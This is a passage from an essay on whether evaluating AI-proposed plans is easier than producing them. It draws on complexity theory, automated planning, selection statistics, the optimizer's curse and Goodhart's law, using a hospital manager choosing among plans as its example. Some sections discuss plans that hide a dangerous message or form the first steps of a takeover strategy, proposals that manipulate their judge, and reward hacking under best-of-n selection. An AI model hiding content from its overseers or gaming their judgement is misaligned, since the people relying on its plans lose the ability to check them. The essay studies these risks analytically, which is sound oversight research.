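Someone who completes a check may still not understand what she has checked. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls that his doctoral adviser gave him a difficult manuscript in 1985. He worked on it for many hours until he felt he had checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none to offer. This lack of intuition matters little for a theorem, which stays true, but a manager who verified a plan this way would not know what to change when a ward closed or a doctor left.

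### When making is easier than checking

In one sense, generating can't be easier than evaluating, although Wentworth's halting program was meant to show that it can. Suppose an algorithm finds correct answers in a million steps. Anyone who doubts an answer can use the record of the run as a certificate and follow it line by line, which also takes about a million steps. So if the checker may use any valid system of proof, checking never has to take many more steps than finding. This is why every problem in P is also in NP. The checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

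The argument rules out a negative gap, but the gap can still be zero. If the only valid proof is the full record of the work, checking it saves no effort. The argument also applies only to an algorithm that people know to be correct. Suppose the manager obtained a complete record of the computation that produced the queue-rule plan. By repeating the computation, she could confirm that the AI system wrote the plan, but not that the plan would shorten waits, because nobody has proved that the system writes only plans that do.

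The result changes when the checker gets the finished object without a record of how someone made it. Multiplying the primes 1,009 and 1,013 gives 1,022,117. A stranger who sees only the product and has to decide whether it has exactly two prime factors can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but all 168 primes below 1,000 fail before 1,009 works. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a tiny fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer answer the stranger's question in a reasonable time. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime, but they do not count its factors.

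If the two primes are written beside the product, the question becomes easy again, because the stranger can multiply them and run a fast test to confirm that each is prime. Leike's encrypted picture of a dog is also easy to check with the key, which serves as the certificate. Whoever writes a program that halts can likewise state how many steps it runs for, though that number may be too large for anyone to use. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on what the maker provides as well as on the object.

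The example of factoring into primes depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. Much of today's encryption depends on this too, and may be less secure than it was. In early December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). No AI company has publicly announced a way to break RSA, the best-known system based on factoring, according to *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026). A fast factoring method would invalidate this example but not the point about the missing record.

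This gives the manager a reason to care what information comes with a plan. An AI system may have found the queue rule by noticing that ambulances cluster after school hours. If it gives her only the rule, she lacks the observation that would help her check it, like someone given a product without its prime factors. But a plan may have no short certificate. The system may have tuned thousands of numbers until simulated waits fell, in which case there is no observation to pass on.

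### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P differs from NP, finding is sometimes harder than checking, but the difference could still be modest. To argue for a larger difference, theorists rely on a stronger conjecture, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. They conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some number c above zero that may be small but is the same for all algorithms and all n.

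Decades of limited progress made this plausible. By August 2026, the best known running time was about 1.307^n, or 2^(0.386n), according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record. For 100 doctors, that means about 400 billion steps instead of 10^30, but the work still doubles with every two or three doctors added. In lecture notes from 2024, *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame described the best algorithms for satisfiability and other NP-complete problems as barely improving on brute force.

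On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the hypothesis was false, and Anthropic soon posted a refutation of its own. Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm runs in

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The same bound holds if each rule has four parts, or any other fixed number, although C may change. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions instead of only saying whether one exists. An internal research model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (pieces of text) with no human input. Both companies supplied Lean proofs, and other researchers posted simpler arguments within days.

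The expression 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. For any positive c, even a millionth, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, which the hypothesis ruled out. But n may have to be very large. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be about 0.97n for a million variables, worse than the old record of 0.386n. The new algorithm would overtake the old one only at around 2^560 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

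The real constants are much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's proven bound beats the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover was at about 2^33,858 clauses, and Majdoddin lowered this to about 2^420 by improving the algorithm. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat the standard technique in practical SAT solvers.

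The refutation also does not cover all of NP. Fortnow notes that it brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithms for it still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities. Some other problems do benefit, because translating them adds few enough variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover among them, which is the problem of picking a small set of points in a network that touches every link.

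The presumed gap between finding and checking has narrowed slightly. Before October, most theorists assumed that 3-SAT takes 2^(cn) steps to solve and polynomial time to check. It is now known to take at most 2^(o(n)) steps to solve. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to a weaker conjecture from 1990, and proves it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^a) steps for any a below 1. If that is true, the gap is still almost exponential, and many results that relied on the old assumption survive with slightly weaker bounds. The proven gap has not changed. P versus NP is still open, so nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

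The episode is still a warning, because the failed hypothesis rested largely on nobody having found a better algorithm, and so does much of the confidence in P ≠ NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, a related statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication, as he wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Such small adjustments after such large results suggest that he saw the failed hypothesis and P ≠ NP as fairly independent.

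### A person with a plan in hand

None of this affects how quickly the manager can check a rota. The gap narrowed because finding became easier in principle, and checking still takes her five steps. Even if someone proved that P equals NP and supplied a practical algorithm, she could check rotas exactly as before and would have a better source of them. P ≠ NP is neither necessary nor sufficient for her purposes, because she needs to be able to check a rota, and P ≠ NP would only put some of the finding out of a machine's reach.

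Complexity theory helps explain how the manager can check a plan that she couldn't have found herself. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that it matters philosophically how long a computer takes to solve a problem, not just whether it can. One of its topics is the problem of logical omniscience, which is that many theories of knowledge imply that a person knows everything that follows from what she knows. The manager knows her 400 rules and the names of her 100 doctors, and together these determine which rotas are valid, yet she may not know a single valid rota. An AI system that gives her one tells her something new, even if it uses only facts she already knew.

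Sometimes the AI system has added only the search. The person choosing among the plans can then check the plan completely, however much computation went into finding it. This bears on Yudkowsky's argument that a plan beyond human ability must use something about the world that people do not know.

The early-discharge plan, by contrast, works only if emergency patients are mostly waiting for beds, the pharmacy can prepare medicines in time and relatives arrive in the morning. She could not derive these facts from her rules even with unlimited computing time. A certificate could show that a forecast of shorter waits follows from a model of the department, but someone would still have to judge whether the model resembles the department. Problems in NP are stated exactly, and much of the difficulty here is in writing such a statement. The Lean proofs had a small version of this problem, because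 a computer confirmed each step but Szeider still had to read OpenAI's formal statement to check that it expressed the intended result.

The analogy therefore covers mainly the first of the judge's four jobs, verifying that a plan meets a stated condition. It applies well to the budget, the legal limits on hours and the rota. It does little to help her decide whether the fast track is better than the evening shifts, or whether either is worth doing.

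Even among plans with stated conditions, a rota is unusually simple, because it does not depend on what happens after she approves it. The queue-rule plan has to work for whatever mix of patients arrives each evening, and success on one evening does not show that it will work on the others.

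## What has to be checked in a plan

When the hospital manager calls the early-discharge plan good, she is making at least five claims: that the steps will free up beds, that no other plan would do it better, that nobody will come to harm, that the plan will still work on a bad night, and that free beds are what the department needs. She may be able to prove one in a minute and never settle another. Researchers in automated planning, the field that builds programs to find plans, have worked out how hard most of these claims are to check.

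### Reaching the goal

Planning programs often use STRIPS, a formalism from 1971, to describe the world as a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To check a plan, a program starts from the initial facts, confirms that the first action's preconditions hold, updates the facts and moves on to the next action. The plan is correct if every precondition holds when checked and the goal is true at the end.

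Suppose the plan for one inpatient is to prepare his medicines at nine, send him home at nine-thirty, clean the bed and bring up an emergency patient. The check fails at the first step because preparing medicines requires the pharmacy to be open, and it opens at ten. The manager spotted this from memory. A program would detect it in a fraction of a second, but only if someone had put the pharmacy's hours into the model.

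Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. Planning stays within this memory limit because the algorithm can repeatedly halve the problem. To decide whether a plan of about a million steps exists, it tries every possible halfway state and checks whether half a million steps can lead there and another half a million can lead from there to the goal. After 20 halvings, each check covers a single action. The algorithm stores only about 20 states at a time, and can answer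 "yes" without writing down the plan.

Some plans are too long for a person to read. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A computer can check them almost instantly, but a person reading one move a second would need about twelve days without a break. She could instead check a rule that produces the moves. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disc moves one peg along, always in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. A single proof can show that this rule works for any number of discs.

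The problem becomes easier if the judge insists on a plan short enough to write out. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024), deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-complete, and checking one takes polynomial time. Short plans are therefore like the rota, with the plan itself as the certificate.

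Checking becomes harder if the plan also has to follow set procedures. In *hierarchical* planning, large tasks break down into smaller ones, as when discharging a patient involves reviewing medicines, writing a letter and booking transport. The judge gets a list of actions and has to confirm that together they complete every required task. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proved that this is NP-complete, even when the judge already knows that staff can perform the actions in the order listed. It is hard because one action might serve any of several tasks, so the judge has to work out which action belongs to which task. A proposer that labels each action with its task removes this difficulty.

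Checking gets harder if the procedures have blanks to fill in, such as "move patient X to ward Y". Lin and colleagues proved that checking a finished plan is then at least as hard as finding a STRIPS plan from scratch. In their proof, the list of actions records only that the goal is true. All the planning happens in the breakdown of tasks, which the judge does not see and has to redo.

### Beating every alternative

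Someone can refute the claim that a plan is the best by producing a better one, but confirming it requires ruling out every alternative. Lin and colleagues showed that checking whether a STRIPS plan is the shortest is coNP-complete, which means that a "no" answer has a proof a computer can check quickly, but a "yes" may not. They also point out that the answer depends only on the plan's length, not its actions, so the manager could study the early-discharge plan for a month without learning whether a better one exists. They proved that checking whether a plan is within a few steps of the shortest is just as hard in the worst case.

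But a proposer can sometimes supply a short proof. Suppose a porter has to take five patients up to a ward, one at a time, and each trip takes ten minutes. An AI system gives the manager a 50-minute plan and claims that no plan is faster. Its proof is that, at every point in any plan, at least ten minutes have passed for each patient who has reached the ward. This is true at the start, when no time has passed and no patient has been moved, and it stays true because every trip adds ten minutes and at most one patient. Once all five patients are upstairs, at least 50 minutes must have passed, so the manager can rule out every faster plan without looking at any of them.

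An *invariant* is a statement that is true at the start and that no action can make false. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) had a planner certify its claimed minimum cost with an invariant about which situations are reachable at which cost. The certificate includes proofs that the invariant is true initially, that every action preserves it and that it rules out reaching the goal for less than the claimed minimum. Producing the certificate slows the planner by only a constant factor in the cases studied. In 2026, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* added a computer-checked proof that a valid certificate guarantees the minimum. AI models wrote that proof, the later parts with little human guidance.

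These certificates are meant for machines to read. With the standard search algorithm that Dold and colleagues adapted, the certificate has an entry for every state the search fully explored, possibly millions. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) had earlier tested a different method and found that checking optimality added overhead but was still practical. A certificate also covers only the actions in the model. If the manager can borrow a second porter, five patients may take only 30 minutes, even though the proof for one porter is still correct.

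The manager often doesn't need this claim. She needs a plan that is better than both the department's current practice and her own ideas, and she can compare it with those directly.

### Harm, including hidden harm

If a plan is a fixed list of steps in a fully known world, checking it for known harms is easy, because the program that simulates the plan can look for them after each step. The queue-rule plan is harder to check because the software reacts to whoever is waiting. If it uses 30 yes-or-no facts about the queue, it has more than a billion possible inputs.

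"The software never puts a patient with chest pain behind one with a sprained ankle" is a *universal claim*, meaning it covers all cases. One evening can refute it but cannot confirm it. After 1,000 evenings without a mistake, the manager could be 95% confident that the software fails on fewer than about three evenings in 1,000, which still allows about one failure a year. This assumes that future evenings will be like those in the trial.

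Chip designers face the same problem when they want to show that a circuit can never enter an unsafe state. Helmert and Schindler (2026), in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, describe this as planning with the goal reversed. A plan that reaches an unsafe state is a counterexample, so proving the circuit safe means proving that no such plan exists. Because a circuit can receive so many inputs, deciding whether it can go wrong even in a single step is NP-complete. Invariants help here too by showing that the circuit starts safe and that no input can take it from safe to unsafe. Since 2024, the main competition for programs that check circuits has required such certificates.

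This method works for harms that someone has described precisely. A reader of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* raised a harder case, in which a plan's wording or choices conceal a dangerous message. Even a judge who sees the whole plan cannot easily confirm that it contains no such message. The same reader suggested that it might be harder still to check whether a sequence of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world. Each action could be harmless on its own, so the judge would have to consider what the proposer could do next.

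### Chance and opponents

A plan that has to respond to events can branch quickly. If an opponent has three possible replies on each of ten turns, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences of replies. Checking them all at one a minute would take 41 days without a break.

Sometimes a single argument covers every branch of a plan. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 40, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The opponent goes first, and the plan is to take four minus whatever the opponent just took. Each round then removes exactly four counters, so the planner takes the last one in the tenth round. This argument covers all 59,049 sequences of moves the opponent could make, so the judge doesn't have to check each one separately.

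With chance, the judge usually wants to know how likely the plan is to succeed, and one branch tells her little. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give the example of building a sandcastle. An attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there is not. Digging twice and then building gives a 3/4 chance of a moat, so the chance of a castle is

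3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 43.75%.

Trying to build three times without digging works better than this careful-looking plan. It fails only if all three attempts fail, so the chance of a castle is 1 − (3/4)^3, or about 58%. Even with two actions and three steps, it is easy to pick the worse plan by eye.

On larger problems, the calculation is hard for computers too. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete when the model describes the world as a list of facts. A typical PP question is whether *more than half* of all possible rotas satisfy the manager's rules, instead of whether any does. In her example with four doctors, the answer is no, because only six of the 16 satisfy them. She needs a count to prove this, because no single rota is enough. PP contains NP, so evaluating such a plan is at least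 as hard as solving 3-SAT, which illustrated the difficulty of finding answers when the plans involved no chance.

Finding a plan of limited size is probably even harder than evaluating one, because the proposer has to search as well as evaluate. But for plans that can repeat steps, as the queue rule does every fifteen minutes, Littman and colleagues found that evaluating and finding are both PSPACE-complete, so by this measure there is no gap.

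They also found a case where evaluating a plan seems harder than finding one. Suppose the model is small enough to list every state of the world, and a plan may leave the order of some steps open. If a plan's value is its average success over all permitted orders, evaluating it is PP-complete, while deciding whether a good plan exists is only NP-complete. Finding is easier because a proposer can look for a plan with a fixed order, which is easy to evaluate, while a judge has to evaluate whatever plan she receives.

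These results are about deciding exactly whether the probability is above a threshold. Estimating the probability takes much less computation. If the simulator is realistic, the manager can simulate 10,000 evenings under the new rota and learn the chance of a long queue to within about one percentage point. But sampling is poor at finding rare disasters, and it does not protect her from opponents, who look for the branch where the plan fails. A neighbouring hospital can be something like an opponent. If waits fall, it may start sending over its own patients, and a simulator based on last year's arrivals would not include them.

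### The right goal

Suppose one doctor has ten patients waiting. Nine have minor injuries that take ten minutes each, and the tenth is seriously ill and needs an hour. If the doctor sees the seriously ill patient first, the average wait is 90 minutes. If she sees that patient last, the average falls to 45 minutes. A plan to "halve the average wait" could put the seriously ill patient last and pass every check so far. It reaches the goal, no other order gives a lower average, and it breaks no written rule.

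Wentworth's refrigerator example raises the same problem. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he said that even a perfect simulation of himself would not let him write a test for whether a refrigerator fits his long-term values, because those values differ from both what he says he values and what he chooses. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best would not help either, because it would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he could not tell which assumptions were right. He gave this as an example of his claim that most real-world problems are outside NP.

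Another commenter replied that Wentworth had given the wrong reason. Counting all the valid rotas for 100 doctors is probably outside NP, but it can still be done slowly by checking every possible rota and counting the valid ones. Nobody can describe even a slow procedure for finding the refrigerator that best serves Wentworth's values, because he has no specification of what to look for, and more computing power would not supply one. If he could write a quick formula that scored each refrigerator, the problem would be easy, since he could score them all and take the best.

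This reply seems right about the refrigerator, but it fits Wentworth's connector maker less well. He may know exactly what a good connector does but lack evidence about his own, because finding out which of the product's 100 parts failed would be a large project in itself. The manager could face both problems. She may not know how to weigh an old man's comfort against another patient's wait, and if waits fall after she changes three things at once, she will not know which change caused the drop.

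Seeing plans can help with the first problem. Behnke, Höller and colleagues (2016), in *Change the Plan*, note that users may dislike a planner's solution and may not know their preferences in advance. They conclude that planners should let users change the plan. The manager might never have listed "relatives can collect frail patients" as a condition, but she noticed she cared about it when she read a plan that ignored it. A menu with very different plans gives her more chances to notice such things, though she still can't know when she has noticed them all.

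The five claims call for different work from the judge and different help from the proposer:

| Claim | What the judge must do | What a proposer could supply |
|---|---|---|
| The steps reach the goal | Simulate the steps in a model of the world | The steps, with a label saying which task each one serves, or a short rule if the list is too long |
| No better plan exists | Rule out every alternative in the model | A proof that no plan can cost less |
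| Nothing harmful happens or is hidden | Rule out every harm for every input | An invariant for each known harm, and a format that leaves little room to hide anything |
| The plan survives chance and opponents | Estimate the chance of success, and find an answer to every reply | A simulator with its assumptions, and a rule that covers all replies |
| The goal is the right one | Work out what she wants | Very different plans, with their side effects spelled out |

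### Plans built to be checked

A judge can also refuse plans in forms that are hard to check. A commenter on Wentworth's halting example pointed out that it is possible to write harmless HTML, the code that web pages are made of, but hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. Many websites therefore accept only a simpler notation from users for things like headings and links. Another commenter applied the idea to programs: a program without loops or calls to itself obviously halts, so a judge who accepts only such programs doesn't have to solve the halting problem.

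Restricting plans to make them easier to check rules out some good ones. Banning loops, for example, excludes many useful programs. In hierarchical planning, Behnke and colleagues showed that checking a plan takes only polynomial time if every procedure lists its steps in a fixed order. But a nurse who follows such procedures has to finish discharging one patient before starting on the next, even if she spends most of that time waiting for the pharmacy.

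Restrictions can also make plans harder or easier to find. Littman and colleagues compared unrestricted plans with plans of limited size in a world small enough to list all its states. If the planner can always see the current state, finding a good unrestricted plan takes polynomial time. Finding a good short one is NP-complete, because the same instructions have to work in many states instead of naming the best action for each. If the planner sees only part of the state and there is no time limit, short plans are the easier case. Deciding whether a good one exists is still NP-complete, but no algorithm can always tell whether a good unrestricted plan exists.

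The manager could restrict the queue rule to a fixed ranking of four kinds of patient. There are only 24 such rankings, so she could have a computer simulate all of them and look for any that leave someone seriously ill waiting too long. She could also confirm that no other ranking is better than the one she picks, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Suppose the best ranking cuts the average wait by 30 minutes, the original software's plan would have cut it by 40, and her own plan would have cut it by 15. If she insists on a plan she can check, the average wait is 10 minutes longer than with the software's plan but 15 minutes shorter than with her own. If the best ranking cut the wait by only 10 minutes, she would do better to use her own plan.

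The person choosing a plan may not have to simplify all of it. If the plan is software that orders a queue of patients, it could compute the order by any method, as long as a short final step moves every patient with chest pain to the front. A programmer could verify that step in a few minutes, and it would keep those patients from waiting behind others however complicated the rest of the software was. Other harms would need their own steps, and with enough of them the rest of the software would have little effect on the order.

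## How much is gained by picking the best of several plans

The manager has no proof of most of what matters in a plan, so she relies on impressions, some of which are wrong. Her gain from choosing depends on how wrong they are, how much the plans differ and how many she reads. A simple statistical model combines these three factors. It assumes an honest proposer, meaning one that does not shape its plans to win her approval.

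### The selection formula

Suppose every plan has a quality score, and the scores of the AI system's plans follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures their spread. The manager's *judging accuracy*, ρ, is the correlation between how good the plans look to her and how good they are. At ρ = 0 her impressions are worthless, and at ρ = 1 she ranks every plan correctly. If her impressions also follow a bell curve and she picks the best-looking of n plans, the expected quality of her pick is

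μ + ρσm(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The best-looking of ten plans looks, on average, 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical plan. But a plan can look good because it is good or because the manager has misjudged it. If ρ, the correlation between how good plans look and how good they are, is 0.5, a plan that looks one standard deviation better than average is, on average, only half a standard deviation better. The best-looking plan is therefore, on average, 0.77 standard deviations better than a typical plan. If a standard deviation of quality equals 10 points, the manager gains an average of 7.7 points over picking a plan at random.

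Animal breeders have long used the same reasoning to predict how much a herd will improve. The Groen Kennisnet textbook chapter *Selected proportion and selection intensity* lists the three factors as variation, the accuracy of selection and the proportion of animals selected.

Few people know their own ρ, but it is related to something easier to measure, which is how often a judge picks the better of two random plans. That probability is

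1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, credits the formula to Dunlap and illustrates it with heights. The correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is about 0.40 in a classic dataset, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time. For plans with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two formulas give:

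| Judging accuracy ρ | Picks the better of two plans | Gain from 2 plans | Gain from 10 plans | Gain from 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.8 | 7.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 4.5 | 12.3 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 5.6 | 15.4 | 25.1 |

A judge who picks the better plan in two out of three pairs gets half the gain a perfect judge would get from the same set of plans. The table also shows that going from ten plans to a hundred adds less than going from one to ten.

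### What the proposer adds and what the judge adds

Say the manager's own plan would score 50, and the AI system's plans average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If she picks one of ten at random, she can expect 60. With ρ = 0.5 she can expect 67.7, and with perfect judgement 75.4.

Her score of 67.7 is 17.7 points above her own ability. Ten of those points come from the proposer, and she would have gained them by picking a plan at random. The other 7.7 come from her choice. In the formula, μ is the proposer's contribution and ρσm(n) is hers, so only the second term is steering.

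If the AI system's plans instead average 40, her pick from ten plans is worth 47.7 at ρ = 0.5. Her judgement adds as much as before, but she would have done better with her own plan, and she would have to read 28 AI plans to match it. At ρ = 0.8, her pick is worth 52.3. Optimists about evaluation need this case, because her choice takes the result past 50.1, which neither she nor a typical AI plan could reach.

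*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026), a paper on robots that choose among candidate actions, splits the second term, the gain over a random pick, into "candidate opportunity" minus "selection loss". The opportunity is how far the best candidate exceeds the average one, and the loss is how far the chosen candidate falls short of the best. With ten plans and ρ = 0.5, the opportunity is 15.4 points and the loss is 7.7. If the ten plans are nearly identical, there is almost no opportunity, however good the judge is, because σ in the formula is the spread among the plans she sees.

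Selection loss can grow quickly as a checker becomes less accurate. In an experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model answered grade-school mathematics problems correctly 20.9% of the time. Choosing among 32 answers with a perfect checker raised that to 77.2%. The figure fell to 53.1% when the experimenters flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts, and to 28.7% when they flipped 30%. A checker that looked only at the format of the answer scored 21.3%, about the same as picking at random, because format had little to do with whether an answer was right.

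A random pick may be the wrong baseline, though, because the AI system could rank its own plans and deliver the top one. If its accuracy is 0.8, the manager would get 72.3 by leaving the choice to it, and 4.6 points less by overruling it with her own judgement, which has an accuracy of 0.5. If she combined the two opinions in the best possible way, and their errors were independent, she could expect 72.7, so her judgement would add only 0.4 points.

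This calculation assumes that she and the AI system are estimating the same thing. Her judgement adds much more if it covers things the system doesn't know, such as when the pharmacy opens or how she feels about sending frail people home before anyone can collect them. A weak judge who has information the proposer lacks can improve the choice more than a strong judge who only repeats what the proposer already took into account.

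Even when picking among plans beats the alternatives, the judge may not have relied on the plans she was shown. She might have worked out an answer herself and then looked for the plan that matched it. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) raises this problem for models that answer questions about videos. A checking model that beats a majority vote among the candidate answers may be good at selecting, or it may simply be better at answering the questions. The paper separates the two by measuring how much each checker gained from seeing the candidates. Of five checkers, the weakest gained the most. If people are similar, those least able to plan would gain the most from seeing several plans. However, the weak checkers also tended to favour answers in certain positions in the list instead of relying on the video.

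### The optimizer's curse

With ρ = 0.5 and ten plans averaging 60, the manager's pick is worth 67.7 on average. If her estimates are unbiased, meaning that she is as likely to overrate a plan as to underrate it, their spread is 20 points, because they vary with both the plans' quality and her errors. The highest of her ten estimates is then on average 1.54 × 20 = 30.8 points above the mean, or 90.8. She overestimates her pick by about 23 points on average because the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one she has overrated.

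Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). One of their examples has three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall shrinks as the options grow further apart in value, because the choice then depends more on real differences than on errors in the estimates. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* changes the average shortfall for options one unit apart from 0.22 to 0.54. The shortfall is that large even though people pick the best option 73% of the time at that distance.

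The manager can correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the average before acting on it. She should keep a share ρ² of each plan's apparent lead over the average. Here ρ² is 0.25, which gives the correct value of 60 + 0.25 × 30.8 = 67.7. Shrinking leaves the plans' order unchanged if she understands them all equally well, but can reverse it if she doesn't. Suppose she scores the fast track at 80 and the queue-rule plan at 90, but understands them well enough to keep 80% of the fast track's lead and only 20% of the queue-rule plan's. The corrected scores are 76 and 66, so she should choose the fast track.

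She can also use shrinking to decide when to reject all the AI system's plans. If those plans average 40 and her own plan scores 50, an AI plan that looks like 80 can be expected to score 40 + 0.25 × 40 = 50. She should therefore keep her own plan unless the best-looking AI plan seems at least 30 points better. With ten AI plans, she would switch about one time in five and could expect a score of 50.4, instead of the 47.7 she gets by always taking the best-looking AI plan. She needs to know a lot to apply this rule, including the average quality of the AI system's plans and her own accuracy.

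Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived a rule of this kind and measured the curse in AI systems. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most proposed rewrites were harmful, so the option to reject them all should have mattered most there. But over whole runs, the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did not beat keeping whatever scored better. Their formula covers only fresh questions, and reusing the same questions each round changes the problem.

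### Rare, large errors

Under the selection formula, adding another plan never makes the result worse, apart from the time it takes to read. This depends on errors following a bell curve, where very large errors almost never happen. Some quantities are *heavy-tailed*, which means that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Personal wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike human height.

Suppose the manager judges 99 plans in 100 with ρ = 0.5, as before, but one in 100 contains a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point in the forecast, that makes it look hundreds or thousands of points better than it is. Slips are equally common in good and bad plans, and their sizes vary so much that the plan with the biggest slip always looks best. Whenever any plan contains a slip, her pick is therefore no better on average than a random one. With ten plans this happens about 10% of the time, which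 lowers her expected result from 67.7 without slips to 67.0. With slips, her expected result peaks at 67.7 with about 23 plans, then falls to 64.6 with 100 and 60.1 with 500, barely better than a random pick.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general results of this kind. They treated a plan's apparent score as its quality plus an independent error and asked what happens to quality as the required score rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is much less so, expected quality falls back to the average. If the error has light enough tails, as in a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. The results differ because a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error when errors are heavy-tailed, but from a mix of quality and error when both follow bell curves.

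The manager therefore can't fully assess her own judgement from the correlation ρ alone. Two judges can have the same ρ even if one is often slightly wrong and the other is occasionally wildly wrong, but only the first can safely choose from hundreds of plans.

An earlier essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, applied the model to people rating AI-written proposals for alignment research. They thought this was where Wentworth, who doubts that such ratings would work, disagreed with Christiano and Leike. In the model, selecting very hard for highly rated proposals works only if the rating errors are not much heavier-tailed than the proposals' quality. Nobody seems to have measured this for human judges. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which imitate human ratings, and their scores looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous.

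Light-tailed errors are not enough if the errors depend on a plan's quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, an unbiased judge scores outstanding plans perfectly but makes normally distributed errors about middling ones. Given enough plans, the best-looking one will almost always be middling. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish between selection that becomes useless and selection that does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to go with low quality, and stronger selection drives quality towards zero. A reviewer of the Thomas and Kwa essay made a similar objection, that a proposal that manipulates its reader produces errors that are nothing like random noise.

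*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects *best-of-n* selection, the common practice of having a language model write n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. There is then a single best menu size, as with the 23 plans above, but the paper's method for finding it needs examples whose true quality is already known.

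Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bounded how far the chosen answer can fall short of a very good one. Up to constants and a logarithm, the bound is

C/n + ε√n,

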